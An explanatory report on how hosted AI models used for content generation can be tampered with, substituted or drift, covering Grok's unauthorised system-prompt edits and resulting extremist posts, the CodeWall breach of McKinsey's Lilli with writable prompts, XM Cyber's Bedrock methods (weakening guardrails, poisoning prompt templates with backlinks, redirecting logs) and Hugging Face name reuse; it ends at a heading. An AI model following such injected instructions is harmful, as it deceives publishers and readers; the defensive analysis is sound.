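# Tampering, substitution and drift in hosted AI models used to generate content

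## What a hosted model consists of and who can change it

A hosted AI model runs on a provider's computers. Customers send requests over a network and get text or images back. This is called a managed service because the provider buys the hardware, loads the model and keeps it running. Most hosted models are foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that support many different applications. Publishers, retailers and advertising agencies use them to write product descriptions, summaries and captions in large quantities.

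A customer of a managed service gives up the ability to inspect the model, whereas a company that runs a model on its own machines can check the files against the originals. The customer sees only the requests and answers, and has to rely on the provider's account of most of what happens in between. If somebody alters the model or its instructions, swaps it for another, or updates it without notice, the customer may have little besides the answers to detect the change.

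### One request, from template to shop page

A hypothetical household goods retailer uses a hosted model to write 10,000 product descriptions a day. Its software builds each request from a template, which is fixed wording with gaps for the product's name and facts. For a steel kettle, it fills in the capacity and wattage from the product database and specifies a length of 80 words.

The request may go first to a router (also called a gateway, relay or proxy), which forwards requests to one or more model providers. A router gives the retailer access to many models through one account and lets work continue when one provider is down. On OpenRouter, a commercial router, several companies may host the same model. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes the default way of choosing among them. OpenRouter compares the hosts on price, speed and failure rate, then picks one at random for each request,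 with better hosts more likely to be picked. Hosts that compare badly still get a small share of requests so that OpenRouter can notice if they improve. The kettle text and the toaster text, requested a second apart, can therefore come from different companies' machines. Cloud platforms run routers too, and Microsoft's also chooses which model to use from a pool (InfoQ, 2026).

The request then reaches an endpoint, the network address and model name that customers send requests to. The system prompt is sent with it and contains standing instructions that the model receives before each request. The retailer's instructions might be to use British spelling and make no health claims. Anyone who handles the request on the way can add their own instructions.

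The model itself consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, often many billions. Software splits the text into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) and uses the weights to calculate how probable each possible next token is. For example, after "This 1.7-litre", the model might give "kettle" a probability of 0.6, "steel" 0.3 and "jug" 0.1. The logarithms of these figures, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, are called log probabilities. Adding the log probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives a score for the whole text. Some services return log probabilities; OpenAI's interface, for example, has a request option for them called logprobs. They help anyone checking a model to detect small changes in the weights, which might move 0.60 to 0.57 without changing the visible words.

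The software then picks one token from the list, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Two related settings, top_p and top_k, remove the least likely tokens from the list. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation until the description is complete.

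Before generated text reaches the customer, it may pass through a guardrail, a filter that checks requests or answers and blocks or edits some of them. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while the model is still writing. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and OpenAI withholds the answer if it fails the review. Customers control other guardrails, such as the configurable ones offered by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which can detect personal information. A personal-data filter might flag a designer's name in a description of a kettle, though the description would rarely trigger a filter for biological misuse.

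The retailer checks the text's length, screens it for banned words and compares it with the facts in the database, then publishes it on the shop page.

Everything besides the weights that shapes the answer, from the system prompt and filters to the hardware and routing, makes up the serving configuration.

### Model names that move and model names that stay

The retailer picks its model by name, which may be an alias or a snapshot. An alias may move to newer versions. OpenAI repointed its alias chat-latest in August, October and November 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), and recommends other names for production work. Google (2026) switched gemini-flash-latest to one model in January and to another in May. A snapshot is meant to stay on one version so that behaviour remains consistent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

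Snapshot names used to include a date, but some no longer do, so the only safe way to tell a snapshot from an alias is to look up each name. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, but gpt-6-astra is a snapshot with no date.

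A snapshot's behaviour can also change. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a name fixed, but its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and it acknowledges that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. According to Anthropic, a customer who notices a shift in a previously stable model should suspect the infrastructure first.

Cloud platforms add another name to track, that of the customer's "deployment" of a model. On Microsoft's platform, customers create the deployment and choose its upgrade policy. It can move when a new default version arrives, move when the current version expires, or never move automatically, in which case it stops working once Microsoft retires the version. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. Customers can look up the current version in the platform's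 portal or through software. A retailer that accepted automatic upgrades when it built the pipeline, and whose notices go to an employee who has since left, will experience the upgrade as an unannounced change.

### Who controls each part

| Part | Who can change it | What the retailer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Template, product data, quality check | Retailer | Everything |
| Choice of host or model by a router | Router operator, within limits the retailer sets | Whatever the router reports |
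| System prompt | Retailer; also the router operator and the provider | Its own instructions |
| Weights | Model developer; for open weights, each host | The model name, sometimes the stated precision |
| Sampling settings | Retailer or provider, depending on the model | The settings it sent |
| Guardrails | Developer, cloud platform or retailer | Its own rules; otherwise only blocked or altered answers |
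| Hardware and serving software | Whoever runs the computers | Almost nothing |

Who "the provider" is depends on how the retailer buys the model. If it buys directly from the developer, one company trains and runs the model. If it buys through Bedrock, Amazon's managed service for foundation models, the developer gives its software to AWS, which copies it into accounts that AWS owns and operates. Developers have no access to those accounts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. An intruder at the developer could still corrupt a model before delivery, but could not use those accounts to reach the copy already in service. The separation is less complete for data, because access to certain models requires a setting that lets AWS share prompts and answers with the developer.

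When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't control what a host does with its copy. Hosts have an ongoing incentive to cut costs, usually through quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 35. It also rounds each weight much more coarsely, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. The loss is often hard to notice, though OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts. OpenRouter lets customers restrict requests to hosts at a given precision, but one of the listed values is "unknown", and without a restriction, requests can go to hosts at any of the listed values.

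Providers have been taking more control over sampling. Google deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top_p and returns no log probabilities, which also removes one way of checking the model. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the three settings and that they have no effect if sent. Settings can also be ignored on models that support them, because OpenRouter's default routing may send a request to a host that doesn't recognise a setting and disregards it. A retailer that requests temperature 0 may therefore get something else without seeing an error message. It can avoid this by telling OpenRouter to use only hosts that support every setting in the request.

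The retailer knows about the rest mostly second-hand. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* says that if a customer supplies a list of backup models, the "model" field in the reply names the one that was finally used. This is useful, but it is OpenRouter's own statement. The location of the computers can also vary. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes regional endpoints on the cloud platforms, which keep requests in one area, from global endpoints, which send them wherever there is capacity.

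### Tampering, substitution and drift

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, its configuration or its answers. For example, someone with a stolen password adds an instruction to the retailer's system prompt to recommend a particular descaler in every kettle text and link to the shop that sells it.

Substitution means serving a different model from the one named, whether or not the customer is told. For example, the retailer might pay a router operator for an expensive model, while the operator sends half the requests to a cheap one and labels every answer with the expensive model's name. Using a backup model from the retailer's own list is also substitution, but it is legitimate.

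Drift is a change in a model's behaviour while its name stays the same. The retailer's provider updates a safety classifier, and the texts for kitchen knives become vague about their sharpness, even though nobody has broken in and the weights are the same.

The categories overlap somewhat. A host that replaces a 16-bit copy with a 4-bit one has caused drift, but if it had advertised the 16-bit copy, many customers would call it substitution. The categories differ in who made the change, with what permission and after what promise, and a product text shows none of this. Suppose the kettle descriptions turn short and bland one Monday. An intruder may have added "be brief" to the instructions, the router operator may have switched to a cheaper model, the developer may have moved an alias, or a colleague at the retailer may have edited the template on Friday. In each case, the response can carry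 the usual model name in the usual format. The retailer can use its own records to rule out the colleague, but the evidence for most of the other causes is in logs and access records that belong to someone else.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Comparing today's answer with yesterday's doesn't by itself show whether a model has changed, because sampling involves a random draw and the same request normally yields different texts. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes chat outputs as non-deterministic by default, and as only "(mostly) deterministic" when a customer fixes the "seed", the number that starts the random draw, and keeps everything else the same.

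Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top token, the same request can produce different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up its sums. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, so their traffic changes the rounding in the retailer's request. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then based on different text.

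The laboratory measured the effect by sending an open-weights model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the laboratory rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten software was slower. On a separate test job, the better version of it took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. A retailer can't choose to use the slower software, because that decision belongs to the provider.

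Any test for whether a model has changed therefore has to compare sets of answers. If a brand appeared in 5 of 100 kettle texts last week and 9 of 100 this week, chance could easily explain the difference. If it appeared in 500 of 10,000 texts last week and 900 of 10,000 this week, for the same mix of products, chance would not explain the difference.

### Why content generation is exposed

The volume of text that makes such comparisons possible also increases the damage from tampering. A staff writer bribed to praise a descaler can spoil a few dozen texts a day, while one line added to the system prompt affects all 10,000 texts the model generates daily.

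Quality checks offer limited protection because they judge texts one at a time. Descriptions that call one brand's kettle "sturdy" and another's "lightweight" can each be accurate, well spelled and the right length. The slant exists only across hundreds of texts, where one brand always gets the more favourable word. Faulty code often crashes or fails a test, but a product text with the wrong emphasis is published without any such warning.

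An inserted link is more concrete, and a check that compares every link with a list of approved sites will catch it. Human spot checks are much weaker. If an attacker puts the link in 1% of pages, or 100 a day, an editor who reads a random 50 of that day's pages has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. The editor would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

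## Changed instructions and filters: Grok, McKinsey's Lilli and Amazon Bedrock

The easiest way to change what a hosted model writes is usually to edit its system prompt or guardrails. Changing a system prompt means editing a few lines of text, and the new wording applies from the next request. Guardrails on cloud platforms are almost as easy to change because they consist mostly of settings. Changing the model's weights is harder because it requires a training run or write access to files that can exceed 100 gigabytes.

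Who can edit a model's instructions depends on where they are stored. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, holds the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and says unapproved edits changed the bot's answers twice in 2025. The consulting firm McKinsey keeps the prompts of Lilli, its internal assistant, in its own database, which an outside security company gained access to in 2026. Amazon Bedrock customers can store prompts and guardrails in their AWS accounts, where anyone with the right permissions can edit them. Grok's altered answers reached the public, but there is no evidence that anyone altered Lilli's prompts. The Bedrock findings are a security vendor's demonstrations, not reports of an attack.

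### Grok: edits made inside the provider

Grok answers questions on the social network X, partly through a bot that replies publicly to users' posts. In February 2025 users noticed that its search instructions told it to ignore sources that named Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit on 23 February. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), he blamed an employee who "thought it would help", and xAI reversed the change after users reported it. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and should have asked for confirmation first. A former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, then publicly asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

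The February edit would have been hard to detect from the answers alone, because an answer that leaves out a source looks like any other answer. After the much cruder May edit, the bot inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, starting in the early hours of 14 May 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* includes examples of such replies to questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

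xAI explained itself on X late on 15 May, US time. Most of its statement appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, xAI said, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a code review process for prompt changes. In such a process, a second person normally approves an edit before it takes effect. xAI said the process "was circumvented", but did not explain how or name the person responsible. It restored the earlier prompt and made three promises:

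- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code;
- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems miss.

The second promise implies that an insider made the change, but it does not answer De Kraker's question. Either xAI already had the review process in February and it failed twice in three months, or xAI introduced it later and it failed within twelve weeks.

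Grok's contradictory answers didn't help identify the cause. When CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the claims, the bot generated a denial. Several of its replies to users stated that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A model generates statements about its instructions in the same way as any other text, so a publisher that suspects tampering can't settle the matter by asking the model.

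The instruction may also have affected subjects its writer did not have in mind. On 15 May the bot cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be because the altered prompt reportedly called for scepticism towards "mainstream narratives" in general. That is plausible but weakly supported, since the wording came from a prompt that Grok had recited, and xAI did not confirm the connection. By 21 May the bot was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

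xAI gave a different cause for the July 2025 failure. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that runs upstream of the bot. The update unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which changed how the bot interpreted users' posts, xAI said in a thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The bot then drew directly on posts by X users, including extremist ones. It praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI paused the bot's public replies on the evening of 8 July, removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system.

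If that account is right, the July incident was an operating error rather than tampering, because xAI's staff had permission to release the update. But the account may be incomplete. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had deliberately added a line to its public prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Outsiders can't tell how much of the bot's behaviour came from the approved line and how much from the old instructions.

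The May and July statements both concern the public bot on X. They are not evidence that text generated through xAI's interface for business customers also changed. A retailer that buys a model from any provider is exposed to the same kind of edit, but would probably take longer to notice it. Thousands of X users saw and compared Grok's replies within hours, and a shop's product descriptions don't get that scrutiny.

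### What a published prompt can prove

xAI's public collection of prompts, called grok-prompts, gives outsiders wording to examine and a history of changes to compare with the bot's behaviour. It has been useful. Reporters could connect the July posts with a specific line that xAI had added days earlier because the line was public.

However, the collection shows only what xAI has uploaded, which may differ from what the model receives. In its explanation of the July failure, xAI quoted an instruction from the prompt that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the history of the published prompts. Anyone who checked the collection during those 16 hours would not have found the instruction, which by xAI's own account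 was shaping the answers. xAI was copying prompts to the site by hand, and Willison recommended that the site update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service.

Automatic publication would fix the delay but still leave gaps. The published files are templates, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes, and like the retailer's, they have blanks for software to fill. If a template has a blank for "additional guidance", the public file looks the same whether the software leaves it empty or inserts a paragraph about South Africa.

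Grok's answers also depend on parts of the system outside the prompt. In April 2025, tests showed that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the probabilities of certain words. Different search results could also explain the change, because Grok looks for material on X and the web. The published prompt could not show which explanation was right. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when The Decoder's concern about these other controls reached him.

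Asking a model to recite its prompt is an unreliable check. In July 2025, an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, refused to recite its prompt. Willison later added two innocent explanations. The page might have failed to display the text properly, or the model might have been searching the web and finding the published prompt for the regular Grok 4. The second possibility is a problem when checking any model with web access, because the model can recite a published prompt that it never received as an instruction.

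A published prompt is therefore best treated as the provider's statement of what the prompt was on a given date. Readers can find a bad instruction in it only if the provider chose to publish that instruction, though the provider takes a risk if it publishes something false. To prove which prompt is in use, a customer would need evidence from the computers running the model, such as attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software and data a computer has loaded.

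### Lilli: a flaw in the customer's own application

McKinsey, like many companies, stores its system prompts in its own software. Its consultants use Lilli to chat, analyse documents and search more than 100,000 internal files. McKinsey's then technology chief told The Stack in 2025 that the company built the application itself and has used models from OpenAI and Cohere for parts of the work. McKinsey is therefore in much the same position as the retailer, which rents its model but manages its own instructions.

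On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at Lilli without giving it a login. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found publicly readable documentation for more than 200 addresses through which other software could use the platform. Twenty-two did not require a login. One had a SQL injection flaw, a very old type of flaw in which an application runs a visitor's text as a command to its database. A widely used scanning tool did not find it. CodeWall wrote that its agent had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the run cost $20 in model usage.

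CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files that it could access. It also found 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including system prompts. These prompts set how Lilli answered questions and cited sources, and what it refused to do. CodeWall said its agent could write to the database that held the prompts.

CodeWall does not report changing any of Lilli's prompts. It says it read some live data, including an employee identifier, established that the flaw also allowed writing to the database, and limited its access to what it needed to confirm each problem. It argues that an attacker could have rewritten a prompt with a single database command, without changing Lilli's code. In its scenarios, an attacker could have slanted financial models and strategic advice, or made Lilli insert confidential information into answers that consultants would then paste into documents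 for clients. An attacker could also have deleted the instructions that kept Lilli from disclosing internal data.

McKinsey replied on 11 March in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), confirming the vulnerability and saying it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey did not dispute that the flaw gave write access, or address whether anyone had edited the prompts before CodeWall found it. Such edits matter more for the reliability of Lilli's answers than whether anyone had read the files.

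Both accounts can be true. An independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), distinguishes between data that an intruder could reach, data the intruder opened and data the intruder copied out. CodeWall's large figures might be counts of database rows, which an intruder can get without opening any messages. The commentary finds the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its access. Price told The Stack that McKinsey had proofread and amended the post before publication. This makes outright invention unlikely, but it does not mean that McKinsey endorsed every number.

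The number of prompts that an attacker could have rewritten is uncertain. A security director quoted in The Stack referred to "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall's count of 95 includes model settings as well as prompts. CodeWall also lists the 95 among its findings from outside the database, although it later says that the prompts were inside it. If a company uses one prompt for most of its output, an attacker could affect all of that output by rewriting that prompt alone.

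CodeWall also claimed that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. The commentary rightly calls this too absolute. A database can log every write if its owner turns that on, and an application can keep old versions of its prompts. Whether anyone would have noticed an edit to Lilli depended on how McKinsey had set up its systems, which outsiders don't know.

The retailer can reduce this risk without knowing where its next software flaw will be. It can keep the prompt outside the database that its public website uses, or let the website's software read the prompt but not change it. It can also have its software calculate a short digital fingerprint of the prompt before each batch of texts and stop if it doesn't match the approved one. The retailer has to store the approved fingerprint separately from the prompt, or an intruder could change both.

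### Bedrock: what a login can change

A company that moves its prompts and filters to a cloud platform no longer needs its own database for them, but it must still decide which staff and programs may edit them. In AWS, every user or program has an identity with a list of permitted actions, such as reading a prompt or deleting a guardrail. The security company XM Cyber studied what people with too many of these permissions could do in Bedrock. Its researcher Eli Shparaga described eight methods in an article the company contributed to The Hacker News in March 2026.

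XM Cyber calls the methods "validated" but reports no victim. It sells security products, and offers the full details in a promotional e-book, *Building and Scaling Secure Agentic AI Applications in AWS Bedrock*. Each method starts from a permission that the attacker already has, perhaps through a stolen login or a job at the company. They don't break into Bedrock, and they leave the models alone. (Theft of the keys that routers use with model providers is a separate problem, which comes up with the LiteLLM compromise.)

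Changing the guardrail is the simplest method. Someone with permission to update a guardrail can lower the threshold at which it blocks text or remove topics from its list, and someone with delete permission can remove it entirely. If the retailer relies on a guardrail to block health claims, either change might allow claims of asthma relief into its air purifier descriptions.

An attacker can do more with a flow, which in Bedrock is a fixed series of steps. The retailer's flow might fetch the product data, generate the text, check it and send it on. An attacker who can edit the flow can add a step that copies everything to outside storage while the flow continues to work normally. The attacker can also change the conditions that enforce business rules. For example, the retailer might have a rule that sends any text about child safety to a human editor, and a small change to the condition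 would stop that text from reaching the editor.

Bedrock can keep logs of prompts and answers. XM Cyber found that an attacker might redirect these logs to their own storage, and so receive a copy of every later request, or delete them to hide what had happened. Many customers may have no such logs, because Bedrock keeps them only if the customer turns them on, which AWS recommends, according to its *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*.

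### One backlink in every text

The finding most relevant to the retailer's business concerns Prompt Management, where Bedrock customers store shared prompt templates. In XM Cyber's example, an attacker adds an instruction to always include a backlink to the attacker's site. Search engines commonly treat backlinks, which are links from other websites, as a sign of quality, so links from thousands of a well-known shop's pages would be valuable to the attacker even if no shopper clicked on them.

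Suppose the retailer uses one stored template for its product descriptions, newsletter and category pages. At 2 a.m. someone with a stolen login adds the instruction to the template. The retailer's software fetches the template for the next product, and the model follows the new instruction along with the old ones. At 10,000 descriptions a day, the retailer has generated about 2,900 altered descriptions by the time its staff arrive at 9 a.m., not counting the newsletter.

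The retailer's usual software controls would not detect the change. When its programmers change the application, they build a new version, test it and install it on the servers. This deployment leaves a version number, a test report and an installation time. Monitoring tools often look for trouble just after a deployment, and programmers start there when something goes wrong. In this case, the same version of the application is running on the same servers, and it still fetches its template from Bedrock correctly. Only the template's text is different, so the deployment records would contain no trace of the change.

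Checking links against a list of approved sites would stop this attack, but not an instruction to slant the wording towards one brand. Keeping edited templates out of production is better protection.

### Fixed versions

AWS's documentation considerably narrows the cases in which XM Cyber's example applies. Prompt Management keeps a working draft and numbered versions of each prompt. AWS's *CreatePromptVersion* describes a version as a "static snapshot" meant for production. An edit changes only the draft, according to the AWS reference text reproduced in gem.sh's *class Aws::BedrockAgent::Types::UpdatePromptResponse*. If the retailer's software requests version 7 by number, the attacker's 2 a.m. edit does not affect the text generated about kettles that morning.

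The protection depends on the application requesting a prompt by version number. A request without one returns the working draft, according to AWS's *GetPrompt*. If a programmer leaves the number out during early trials and never adds it, the application picks up every edit as soon as it is made, so the attack that XM Cyber describes would work against it.

An attacker with more permissions could save the poisoned draft as version 8, but they would still need to make the application use it. If the number 7 is written into the retailer's code, they would have to change the code, which leaves a deployment record. If the number is in a settings file or a flow that they can edit, they could switch versions without a code change or a deployment record. XM Cyber also mentions this route, in which the attacker switches a prompt to a poisoned version so that every flow calling it follows the new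 instructions.

Guardrails also have numbered versions, but an access policy for a guardrail applies to all of them, according to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*. The retailer therefore can't let a junior employee manage old versions while protecting the one in production. But it can have AWS reject any model request that doesn't use a specific version of a specific guardrail. A program under that restriction can't skip the filter, even if someone alters its code.

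A fixed version can still contain faulty text, so each new version should go through the pre-release checks described in a later section.

### Separate permissions

AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* lists separate permissions for editing a prompt, creating a version of it, changing a guardrail, changing a flow and redirecting the logs. Customers can grant these permissions separately, but the sample policy in AWS's *Prerequisites for prompt management* (2026) lets a single role create, edit, version, delete and use prompts, on every resource. AWS adds that customers can narrow the policy. A team in a hurry may copy it unchanged, which would let the software that writes the kettle texts, or anyone who takes over that software, rewrite the software's instructions.

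AWS recommends a different role for each task. It also advises that operators change prompts and guardrails only through an authorised pipeline, meaning software that applies approved changes, so that nobody edits the live configuration by hand. For the retailer, the division might look like this:

| User or program | Needs to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Software that generates texts | Fetch prompts and call the model | Edit prompts, guardrails or flows |
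| Copywriter | Edit the working draft | Create versions or change guardrails |
| Release pipeline | Create a version and switch the application to it, once a second person approves | Change or delete logs |
| Security staff | Read logs and receive alerts | Edit prompts |

With this arrangement, a thief with the copywriter's login can spoil a draft, but the second person may catch the damage. A thief with the generating software's login can run up a large bill but can't add a backlink to the template. The release pipeline becomes the most valuable target, and a careless approver can still let a bad edit through.

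The permissions matter more than the written procedure. xAI had a review process in May 2025, and somebody bypassed it. If the retailer's rules require a second approval but the copywriter's login can publish a new version without one, the rule works only if the copywriter follows it and nobody steals the password.

Larger companies can also enforce a guardrail across many accounts. A sample log entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* shows a request that passed through two guardrails, one chosen by the application and one enforced by the organisation and owned by another account. An intruder confined to the retailer's marketing account could weaken the marketing team's own filter, but not the one head office controls from another account.

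### Change logs and alerts

Some people need permission to edit prompts, and one of them may be dishonest or have their password stolen. Detecting the tampering then depends on records. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records management operations in Bedrock by default, including edits to prompts and guardrails. Each entry gives the identity used to make the request, its time and the internet address it came from. In the backlink attack, the deployment records would be empty, but CloudTrail would show that someone had used the copywriter's login to edit a template at 2 a.m. from an unfamiliar address.

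CloudTrail is separate from the store of prompts and answers that XM Cyber shows an attacker can redirect or delete. Redirecting that store is a Bedrock operation, so CloudTrail records it. Deleting individual files from the store may leave no entry, because AWS treats operations on stored files as "data events", which CloudTrail doesn't record by default.

By default, CloudTrail also shows customers only recent events, unless they set up a "trail", which continuously copies the entries to storage. Without one, a retailer that discovers a slanted template after many months might find that the entry for the edit is gone. CloudTrail also doesn't record by default each time an application runs a flow or applies a guardrail. Customers can turn on those records for an extra charge, which could be worth paying because the records show whether the guardrail intervened. If a guardrail normally blocks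 40 texts a day and one day blocks none, somebody may have weakened it.

An intruder with broad permissions might also tamper with CloudTrail's records. AWS recommends collecting monitoring data in a central security account, which someone with a login stolen from the marketing team could not access.

A log helps only if someone reads it, and alerts can prompt someone to read it sooner. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, analyses CloudTrail's entries automatically once a customer enables it. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a user who logs in from a new location and removes guardrails. That example does not mention prompt edits, and such services might not flag an edit by a familiar employee from the usual office. The retailer can cover that case with a rule in EventBridge, another AWS service, that triggers an alert whenever a named operation occurs,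 such as an update to a prompt. Since the retailer's prompts should change only through the pipeline, any edit made elsewhere is worth checking with the person who made it.

This division of work follows from AWS's general terms of responsibility. AWS handles incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and customers handle incidents on their own side, including those caused by how they set up access. Bedrock processes a prompt edit made with a stolen but valid login as an ordinary customer request.

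Alerts can also fail to arrive, because AWS delivers Bedrock events on a "best effort" basis, according to its *Amazon Bedrock events*. As a backup, the retailer can run a small program every hour that compares the prompt in use with the approved copy. If an alert doesn't arrive, the backlink will appear in about 400 texts before the program finds it.

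## Untrusted files in model catalogues: reused author names and impersonated models

An attacker can change how a hosted model behaves by getting the hosting service to load the wrong files, without breaking into the computers that run it. The risk is greatest with open-weight models, because anyone can publish an altered copy and several parties handle the files before a managed service runs them.

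### From the author to the endpoint

Developers usually publish open-weight models on Hugging Face, a public site with more than 3 million of them. Each model has a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes, which holds the weights, configuration files and sometimes code. The repository's name combines the author's name and the model's name. Suppose a small company called Hearth publishes a model for writing shop texts as Hearth/product-writer, and the household goods retailer wants to use it without running its own computers.

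The retailer might find the model in a cloud platform's catalogue, such as the one in Google's Vertex AI, and deploy it with a few clicks. The platform then fetches the files and creates an endpoint. This works as intended only if the name Hearth/product-writer still belongs to Hearth.

An employee can instead download the files, put them in the retailer's own cloud storage and import them into Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* lists the weights and several configuration files among the minimum files required. This route depends on the employee choosing the right repository and on nobody changing the files in storage.

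Attackers can also tamper with a model during upload. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. If a customer didn't specify a storage location, the software chose one with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An attacker could claim that name in advance and replace the customer's model on its way to the endpoint. The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google has fixed the flaw, and Unit 42 saw no real attacks.

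### How a stranger could take over a model's name

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), written for Unit 42, describes a simpler method. When an author deletes an account on Hugging Face, the name becomes available again. If Hearth deletes its account, a stranger can register "Hearth", create a model called product-writer and upload any files. Every program or catalogue that requests Hearth/product-writer by name alone will then receive the stranger's files.

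In that case, requests fail between the deletion and the new registration, so users have a chance to notice. They get no such warning if another company buys Hearth and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, even after the buyer deletes the Hearth account. If a stranger then registers the old name, requests go to the stranger's files instead, without any interruption for users.

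The researchers tested the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Among the models that Vertex AI listed as deployable from Hugging Face, they found several whose authors no longer had accounts. They registered one of these authors' names and uploaded a model containing code for a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands on a machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the endpoint's container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The method also worked on Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They removed the code from both models after the demonstrations and report no attacks by anyone else.

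Whoever controls a model's files also controls its weights, so a stranger could have supplied a working model that favoured one brand of descaler. Such a model might go undetected for longer than a reverse shell, since it would not produce the unusual network connections that security staff look for. The researchers didn't test whether a customer would notice the altered text.

Beyond the two platforms, Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose author names were available to register. They also found several such models on Kaggle, Google's data science site.

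### What the platforms changed

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. This gives attackers less time, but one who registers a deleted name before the next scan might escape detection, because the model would appear to have an author again.

Saraf and Balassiano don't mention a specific fix by Microsoft. A newer collection in Microsoft's catalogue, still in preview in July 2026, largely avoids the problem. Microsoft copies each model's weights from Hugging Face once and stores them in its own cloud, according to Hugging Face (2026). If Hearth later deletes its account, new deployments still use the stored copy.

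Hugging Face could also stop reissuing names, as the code-sharing site GitHub does for some widely used projects. When an organisation changes its name, GitHub permanently retires the old combination of owner and project name if, for example, users had cloned the project more than 100 times in the previous week. Strangers can still claim the old names of less popular projects.

### The false Privacy Filter

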